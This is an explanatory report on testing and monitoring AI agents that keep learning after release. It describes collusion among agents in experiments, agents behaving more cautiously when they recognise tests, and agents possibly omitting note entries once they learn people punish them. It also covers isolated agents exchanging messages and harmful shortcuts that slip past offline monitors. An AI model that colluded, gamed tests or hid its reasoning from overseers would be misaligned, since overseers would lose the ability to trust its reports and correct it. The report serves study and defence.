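When at least four agents had to collude for it to benefit them, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another, but the rates rose again in later rounds. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the threshold was six or eight agents, early attempts mostly failed and collusion often almost disappeared.

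Once five agents have colluded successfully, colluding brings the highest reward to any agent that expects them to do it again. The agents were responding to evidence about one another, as learning agents should, and the result was bad because the game rewarded collusion. Their collusion therefore isn't enough to conclude that bad values had spread. In a second game, agents trained to stay loyal to their side in a negotiation did so through all six rounds, while untrained agents defected more often as time went on. This suggests that training can hold up when agents influence one another, though one short game doesn't show how long it would last.

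### What makes the risks larger or smaller

According to the LessWrong post, all the risks it describes are much more severe when updates are unbounded and unreadable, and even more so when many copies share unreadable memories. The experiments mostly fit this view, but each of these properties matters in a different way.

A firm might limit its billing agent's updates by capping it at 50 notes, or by returning it to the tested version every month and keeping only the notes that someone has approved. This would stop small changes from adding up for years. It wouldn't prevent early harm, since Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe with only three memories at a time, and some of Kongsilp's models collapsed after one night of training.

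People can check readable updates but not unreadable ones, and readability helps only if someone reads the update and recognises the problem. Mao and colleagues had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer. The average was 3.9 in one group of tests without safeguards. A person checking the billing agent's notes would probably notice an instruction to skip all tests, but might approve a harmful step inside a long and otherwise sensible procedure.

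Private memory limits how many people a bad lesson can affect. If one firm's agent learns to grant every refund, other firms' agents are unaffected. But pooling feedback from thousands of users can also limit harm, because one user's false feedback then has little effect. Pooling doesn't protect against a bias that most users share, such as a preference for flattery.

An agent that stores what it learns in text files could copy all of it by copying a few files, whereas copying learned weights would require access to the model itself. Despite this disadvantage, the post favors text overall.

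Companies seem somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded and unreadable updates to the public, especially if safer designs can do most office work. Open-source versions will probably appear eventually, and if they are much more capable than the safer designs, companies could feel pressure to follow. A company might also use such agents internally for difficult research and sell tested snapshots of them. This would reduce the risk to the public, but fewer outsiders could see what the agents had learned.

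### Benefits claimed for safety

The LessWrong post also argues that continual learning could make agents safer, most directly by letting people correct mistakes sooner. If the billing agent threatens a customer on Monday, its developer could train it on a better response that night, instead of adding another instruction to its prompt or waiting for the next release. The post acknowledges that a method that works well for teaching skills may not work as well for teaching good conduct. Existing experiments give some reason for caution, since additional safety training restored only part of what Shao and colleagues' self-trained model had lost, and memories of refusals made Zhao and colleagues' agents refuse harmless work.

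Readable memories would also give people something new to inspect. An agent's actions on one day may look harmless, while its notes show that it has been working around a rule for weeks. One reader of the post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember might be better evidence of its values than what it tells people, because memories are harder to fake. This may be true while the agent writes notes only for its own use. If it learns that people read the notes and punish it for certain entries, it may start leaving those entries out.

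A longer memory could also help an agent explain its past behaviour, since scaffolds often discard the reasoning behind it. If an agent recorded why it changed an invoice in March, it could explain the change in June, provided the record is accurate and the agent reports it honestly. The firm could also check that explanation against the invoice and the saved note, which it can't do if the reasoning was discarded.

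## How to test a system that keeps changing

The simplest way to check whether an agent still gets bills right and refuses harmful requests is to retest it after every change. This is practical for an agent that changes a few times a year. If an agent changes every few hours, or separately for each customer, testers cannot retest it after every change. They can try to predict the changes, limit them or inspect them one at a time.

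### How long a test result lasts

Suppose a developer tests a billing agent and finds that it gets 1% of bills wrong, and the firm using it will accept up to 2%. Suppose also that somebody has proved that no single update can raise the error rate by more than 0.05 percentage points. The test result then covers

(2 − 1) / 0.05 = 20 updates.

At one update every five hours, as in Cursor's cycle, 20 updates take 100 hours, or just over four days. After that, the true error rate may still be 1%, but the test no longer guarantees that it is below 2%.

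The 1% error rate is also only an estimate. If it comes from 10 errors in 1,000 bills, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.83%. At that starting rate, the guarantee covers three updates, or 15 hours. A bigger test would help, but measuring the rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 bills.

The proof is the least realistic part of the example, because nobody knows such a bound for a real system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay lists bounds on drift among the tools that are not yet mature. Some of Kongsilp's shopping models collapsed after a single night of training, which is also a reason to doubt that a small bound would hold. Without a bound, a test result strictly applies only to the version tested.

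Testing multiplies when agents learn separately for each customer. If 10,000 firms each have an agent with its own notes, the developer has 10,000 systems to test. Retesting each one every 100 hours takes 72,000 rounds of testing in a 30-day month, or 72 million task attempts if each round has 1,000 tasks.

Testing even an unchanging agent is hard. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out that an agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next, and that testers have no accepted measure of when they have tested enough. Only 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover things like security, speed and privacy. Rerunning such a test suite after every update would mostly check whether the agent can still do its job. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly notes that tests that guard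 against losing old skills protect only the skills they cover.

Testing only at the end of each task misses the stability gap, a temporary drop in performance on old tasks when a network starts learning a new one. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) recommends testing at every learning step when safety is critical, despite the extra computation. Cursor finishes training each checkpoint before releasing it, so its users never get a half-trained model. An agent that updated its weights while answering customers could serve them while its performance was down.

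### Testing paths instead of versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully test every step of a general-purpose agent that learns from each user. They propose testing the paths an agent can take as it learns.

They describe an agent at any moment by its behavioural profile, meaning its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Psychologists similarly describe people by a few lasting traits rather than by everything that has happened to them. If *b*(*s*, *t*) is the profile after turn *t* of session *s*, the behavioural trajectory is the path that *b* follows as the agent gains experience.

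A very simple profile of the billing agent might have two numbers, the percentage of scripts it gets right and the percentage of improper requests it refuses. Suppose the agent starts at (70, 98), reaches (80, 96) after a month and (85, 88) after three. If the firm requires it to refuse at least 90% of improper requests, the agent is unacceptable at three months, even though it gets more scripts right than it did at the start.

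A profile leaves out individual facts and the agent's tools and permissions, which Pacchiardi and colleagues treat separately. This limitation matters to a firm because an agent with an excellent profile will still charge $19.99 for a debt of $1,999 if its note on whether amounts are in cents is out of date.

Their proposal has two goals. The first is to map the profiles an agent can reach and estimate how likely ordinary use is to lead to a bad one and how easily an attacker could push the agent there. The second is to forecast which profile a particular deployed agent is heading toward. The map matters more for harm that develops through ordinary use, and the forecast for spotting an attack in progress.

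To draw the map, testers would use a sandbox, a controlled environment in which copies of the agent go on learning:

1. Testers start many copies from the version they plan to release.
2. Each copy works through a long series of sessions. The requests can follow a script, come from simulated users who react to the agent, or depend on what the agent chooses to do next.
3. At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses the copy's learning and measures its profile.
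4. Learning resumes, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose 200 copies each do 60 days of simulated billing work, and six end with refusal rates below 90%. The developer can estimate that about 3% of similar customers would end up with an unacceptable agent, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. This estimate is much more useful than a single score at release, provided that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

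The same records can train a monitor to predict the profile that testers will measure later, given the agent's state at one moment and the interactions that follow. The monitor's probabilities should be calibrated, so that about a fifth of the agents it gives a 20% chance of trouble get into trouble. It should also raise an alarm when an agent becomes hard to predict.

Pacchiardi and colleagues report no trial of their own to support their argument. They cite Bigelow and others, who built a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context window. Part of the infrastructure for testing agents that save notes already exists. Apple's SCLATE can run ordinary agents through weeks of simulated work and save their state between sessions. Its published results measure how many questions the agents get right, so testers would have to add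 measurements of refusals, honesty and similar tendencies.

### Two ways that prediction could fail

A monitor can learn from past examples only if agents that start out alike and have similar experiences stay alike. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such agents may diverge.

For example, suppose that on Monday one programmer tells her agent "amounts are in cents", and another tells hers "these amounts are in cents". The first agent notes that all amounts are in cents, while the second applies the rule only to invoices. Both write the correct script on Tuesday. On Wednesday both are given a payroll table in dollars, and the first agent divides every salary by 100. Its user objects, so it saves a new note to check with her before any calculation. By Friday the two agents work quite differently because their original instructions differed by one word.

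In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small difference *d* between two starting states grows to roughly *d*e^(λ*n*) after *n* steps, where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose the error in forecasting an agent's refusal rate doubles every session, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 10 percentage points. If testers measure the starting rate to within 0.1 points, they can forecast between six and seven sessions ahead. Measuring it ten times as precisely adds only about three more sessions.

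Testing is also difficult because an agent may settle into one of several stable patterns, which mathematicians call attractors, depending on how it starts. Suppose the billing agent decides doubtful refunds by following the majority of its earlier decisions. If it grants two of the first three, it will grant every later one, because each decision adds to the majority, but if it grants only one, it will refuse the rest. A sandbox that always begins with easy, justified refunds would produce only generous agents, so testers would never see a strict one.

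Nobody knows how common either problem is in real agents. Kongsilp's simulations offer a hint, since two of the five models that learned under the same rules did well and three collapsed. A programmer who corrects mistakes may make diverging agents more alike again, although Pacchiardi and colleagues note that users' reactions can also make them diverge further.

One pair of diverging agents demonstrates the first problem, and one unexpected end state demonstrates the second, but no number of sandbox runs can prove that either problem is absent. A developer can still estimate the risk. If none of 200 randomly chosen runs ends badly, the true share of bad endings under similar use is probably below 1.5%. With 10,000 customers, that could still mean up to 150 bad agents, and the estimate doesn't cover attackers who search for the rare inputs that cause trouble.

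Pacchiardi and colleagues hope that developers will design agents that are easier to predict. An agent could stop accumulating experience before forecasts become unreliable. A circuit-breaker could pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track the agent. Developers could also choose contractive update rules, which shrink the differences between two copies over time. But those differences include what each copy has learned. If every session halved the effect of earlier ones, Monday's remark about cents would have about a thousandth of its original effect after ten sessions. Developers would need rules that reduce accidental differences and preserve useful ones, and it isn't clear that a rule can separate the two.

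### Objections to testing trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer five objections, some better than others.

One objection is that no general-purpose agent that learns can avoid chaos and multiple end states. They reply that only experiments can settle this. That is fair, but their plan depends on at least some useful agents avoiding these problems. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same LessWrong sequence as the post on safety, recommends research on these tests but admits that its authors haven't thought enough about whether the obstacles can be overcome.

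Critics might also say that output filters and similar monitors are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that a filter may miss new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. Whether a filter is enough depends on the harm. One that blocks working malware is effective no matter how the agent learned to write it. But when an agent becomes too generous with refunds, each refund looks reasonable on its own, and the change is visible only in the rising total.

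A related objection is that developers already explore possible behaviours before release, by red-teaming a model and by training it further to see what it could become. The reply is that current practice does not use information about how people will use the agent. This is a difference of degree, since a developer that extended its red-teaming to 60 simulated days would carry out much of the proposal.

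The fourth objection is that thorough testing is already impossible, because users can build new scaffolds around any model. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that testing trajectories would be part of the solution. This reply is weak, because testers who already can't cover every scaffold would have even more to do if they had to follow each one through months of learning. They would have to concentrate on the few scaffolds that most people use.

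Finally, agent developers could test a system after each step, as researchers in traditional online learning do. A general-purpose agent has too many tasks and users for a full set of tests each time, but developers could still run a small set. The billing firm could test its agent on twenty invoices and ten improper requests every night, then send it for full testing if it fails any.

### Limiting, recording and approving changes

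Other remedies put controls on the changes themselves.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on drift | A measure of distance from the tested version | An average can hide the collapse of one ability |
| Update log | A record of each lasting change and its cause | The record doesn't predict what the change will do |
| Approval of each change | A reviewer or test that can recognise a bad change | A safe change and a harmful one can get the same score |
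| Rollback | Saved earlier states, and someone who notices the harm | It can't recall an email, and it may delete good lessons |
| Fixed and adaptable parts | A boundary that the agent can't cross | New notes can change how the fixed parts behave |
| Internal checks | Knowledge of which mechanisms produce safe behaviour | A mechanism can survive without being triggered |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated, with a new evaluation if it strays further. A small experiment in Henry's *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) illustrates why the choice of measure is critical. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own correct solutions to scheduling problems. Its average score fell by only 5.6 points, from 41.7% to 36.1%, but on one type of problem it fell from 66.7%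 to zero. Most of the solutions it trained on were for two other types of problem. The test had only about five problems of each type, so the exact figures mean little, but a limit of ten points on the average would not have triggered a new evaluation. The developer needs a separate limit for each ability that matters.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes limiting how far an updated model can depart from the released checkpoint while the agent is writing. The developer runs both and compares the probabilities they give to each next token. Once the accumulated difference passes a threshold, the released checkpoint takes over. The hope is that the updated model learns to depart from the released checkpoint only where its new knowledge matters most. But a harmful departure can also be short, since "approve" and "reject" may differ by a single token.

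Logs and rollback work best with text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping an agent's skills under version control, so that each change has a date and an author and people can quickly restore any earlier state. It also recommends human review before a new skill becomes permanent, and advises against letting production agents modify their own weights. Even with text, removing a false note may leave others that the agent based on it, so a firm that finds one also has to check what the agent later concluded from it.

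Researchers have tested approval more than any other remedy. The weakest checks only involve reading the proposed change. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a language model compares the old and new versions of a skill, partly to see whether useful rules have disappeared, and accepts the new version if it scores above 0.5 on two criteria. This would catch a deleted rule but could easily miss a plausible instruction that fails in practice. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) goes further by having the agent try each lesson in a temporary state before the program saves, refines or rejects it. Agents using this method saved fewer harmful lessons and did better at their tasks than those using several existing memory methods.

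Xie (2026), in *SoftModel*, applies the idea to the weights of a small neural network that isn't a language model. A working copy learns freely, while users get a separate version that changes only if the working copy beats it on recent data kept out of training. Because the data is recent, the test keeps up with changes in the world. But it guarantees only a better score. A billing agent could pass because it gets more invoices right, even if it now refuses fewer improper requests. The design also assumes an honest operator, so it doesn't protect against someone who feeds it false data on purpose.

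### When a good and a bad update get the same score

In *DoppelVet*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) show why a single score can't be enough. In one of their test environments, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. With either of two updates, the agent arrives in the same number of moves and earns the same task score, but with one of them it knocks the sushi off. If a check sees only the number of moves and the task score, it must accept both updates or reject both, wherever its threshold is set.

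DoppelVet looks for such a twin on purpose:

1. It generates alternatives to the proposed update and runs them on an isolated copy of the agent.
2. It keeps those that get exactly the same result from the existing check, then picks the one whose visible behaviour differs most.
3. A language model compares the agent's behaviour under the two updates and judges whether the proposed one adds a safety risk. It does this twice, with the order reversed, and the program averages the two scores.
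4. The program saves the update only if it passes this comparison and a set of fixed checks. It also records the earlier state, so that it can restore it if trouble appears later.

Duan and colleagues tested this with nine language models as judges. They measured the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. In simple grid worlds like the one with the sushi, the judges' average rose from 0.762 when they saw each update alone to 0.940 when they saw it beside its twin. For written memories in simulated retail and airline customer service, it rose from 0.681 to 0.826. The comparison makes it easier to see that the agent could have done the same job without the harm.

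In another test, agents in the grid worlds updated themselves ten times in a row. Performance or safety degraded at some point in 30.39% of runs without DoppelVet and 0.43% with it, and no run with it ended in a degraded state. A gate that rejected every update would do even better on this measure, so a firm would also need to know how many useful updates get through.

DoppelVet needs about 200 runs to decide on one note if it tests ten alternatives on 20 replayed tasks. If it finds no twin that behaves differently, it leaves the agent unchanged, which is safe but means that the agent doesn't learn. It also needs tasks that it can replay from the same starting point. A firm can do this with a copy of its billing database, but it can't replay a negotiation with a real customer. The judge only identifies the riskier of two behaviours, so the other may also be unsafe.

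Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve, a safeguard that takes less effort than other forms of approval, on the agent OpenClaw. The model that repairs a risky skill may only delete or narrow passages, so it can't introduce new instructions. When a later task calls for a skill, the program ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. The agent retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7% of new-session tasks, down from 35.3%.

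The design of their wider experiment, which also covered Claude Code and Codex, may be as useful as the safeguard. Only the skill library carried over between tasks, and the researchers saved a copy after each update and recorded which skills the agent retrieved. This let them identify the step where a failure began. The setup is close to the sandbox that Pacchiardi and colleagues want, although each episode had only 21 tasks and nobody used the results to forecast what an agent would do next.

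### Keeping some parts fixed

Developers might avoid much of this checking if they could keep the safety-relevant parts of an agent fixed. The Oxford Martin essay proposes separating stable components from those that learn. In ordinary models, safety training and other abilities share the same weights, so nobody knows which weights to keep fixed.

Files are easier to separate into those an agent may edit and those it may not. In *SafeCoEvo* (2026), an agent that improves another agent's safeguards may edit only five kinds of file: instructions, memories, skills, lessons about permissions and a guard policy. It may not change the model's settings, the tools or the program that evaluates the results. Protecting the evaluator is particularly sensible, because an agent that can edit its own test can pass it without improving. But the agent can edit the guard policy, so the rules may change even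 if the code that enforces them stays fixed.

A boundary like this controls which files change, not how the agent behaves. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it read its own notes, even though its weights were fixed. The firm would therefore have to test the fixed and adaptable parts together.

The same essay suggests looking inside the model. If researchers knew that 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those 50 after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. This could be quicker than testing behaviour, and it might reveal damage before the agent starts to misbehave. The essay notes that current methods describe a fixed model and that researchers lack mature tools for following a feature through millions of updates.

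Even if testers use those tools to confirm that an agent has kept every feature involved in refusing, the agent could still comply with a dangerous request because it has learned to classify the request as routine. If the agent learns through notes, its weights will be the same as they were at release, so testers would have to examine what happens inside the model while it reads the notes.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore favours keeping as much learning as possible in readable text. One method it discusses is prompt optimisation, in which a second model studies scored examples and rewrites the agent's instructions without changing its weights. Biddulph and Carroll, who introduced this version, acknowledge that it performs worse than training the weights. The post suggests combining the two and putting the changes that matter most for safety in the instructions.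 Someone would have to know in advance which changes those are, and Composer's unnecessary questions show that a training signal can have effects its designers didn't expect.

### When the agent learns from the test

If an agent learns from everything it does, frequent testing may make it better at passing tests without making it safer, as the Oxford Martin essay warns. The agent could also learn to associate certain signs with testing, such as formal wording or a systematic series of dangerous questions, and behave more cautiously when it sees them.

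The obvious solution is to test a copy with its learning switched off and then delete the copy. If the isolation works, the deployed agent gets no experience from the test. Evaluators should check that it does, because METR has reported on agents that exchanged messages when they were supposed to be isolated. For an agent that learns through notes, switching learning off should mean that it can read its notes but not add to them. Deleting the notes would mean testing the release-day version, which is no longer in use.

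Testing a frozen copy shows how the agent behaves now but not how it will react to new experience. Testers need a second copy for that, one that keeps learning in a sandbox, and they should delete it too. Learning within a session is harder to switch off, because an agent that forgot each message before reading the next couldn't do a long task. Testers can instead run each test in a separate session.

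A developer can still learn from the tests after deleting copies, because choosing between updates by their safety scores favours those that suit the tests. It can reduce this effect by using some tests only occasionally, writing new ones, and letting outsiders hold a set it never sees.

Deleting copies does not stop an agent from recognising tests by other means. It may have read about them in training, or a user may have pasted one into a conversation. Testers can check for this by disguising test requests as ordinary work. If the billing agent refuses 98 of 100 improper requests in the standard test but only 80 of 100 when they arrive among real invoices, the standard test is no longer a good guide to how the agent behaves in use.

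### Watching agents in use

Some faults will get past every test, so developers also monitor agents in use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends releasing updates in stages. In a shadow release, the new version receives copies of real requests, but nobody acts on its answers. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the developer withdraws it if agreed measures get worse. Stricter checks delay useful updates, so the survey suggests making them stricter for agents with powerful tools than for those that can only read. Staged releases suit a developer that updates one model for everybody, but not an agent that writes its own notes at each firm, because no second group of users has the same version.

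In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, issued in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to plan for monitoring after deployment, including user feedback, incident response, recovery and change management. The framework sets no numerical limit on how much a system may change.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use themselves. A separate model reads records of the agents' actions and flags suspicious ones for people to review. This happens after the agent has acted, so it can limit further harm but can't prevent the first instance. To measure how well the monitor works, OpenAI and Anthropic give it made-up records of harmful behaviour and count how many it catches. GovAI considers the companies' current reporting on these tests insufficient.

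Such tests become less reliable when agents keep learning. Suppose agents produce 100,000 records a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag about 509 records, nine of them harmful. Now suppose the agents pick up a harmful shortcut that none of the made-up test records contained, and the monitor's catch rate falls to 30%. The number flagged each day drops from 509 to 503, which nobody would notice. The developer has to keep adding test records based on what its agents have recently learned, and people have to read a random sample of the unflagged records.

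Companies are also paying more attention to long runs. *You don't know what you don't know*, from the newsletter Tecla, reports that OpenAI added evaluations of whole runs, continuous monitoring and stronger user controls after its pre-release tests failed to reveal how one model would behave when it worked alone for longer. Evaluating a whole run means following the steps within one task, which Huo and colleagues also recommend. This can reveal an early mistake that ruins the result, but evaluators still have to compare runs from different months to see whether the agent itself has changed.

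Pacchiardi and colleagues would add a reporting system like the one regulators use to collect reports of side effects from approved medicines. This could reveal problems that no tester or monitor had thought to look for. But it depends on people noticing mistakes and having a reason to report them. A customer who owes $1,999 and is billed $19.99 may not report the error.
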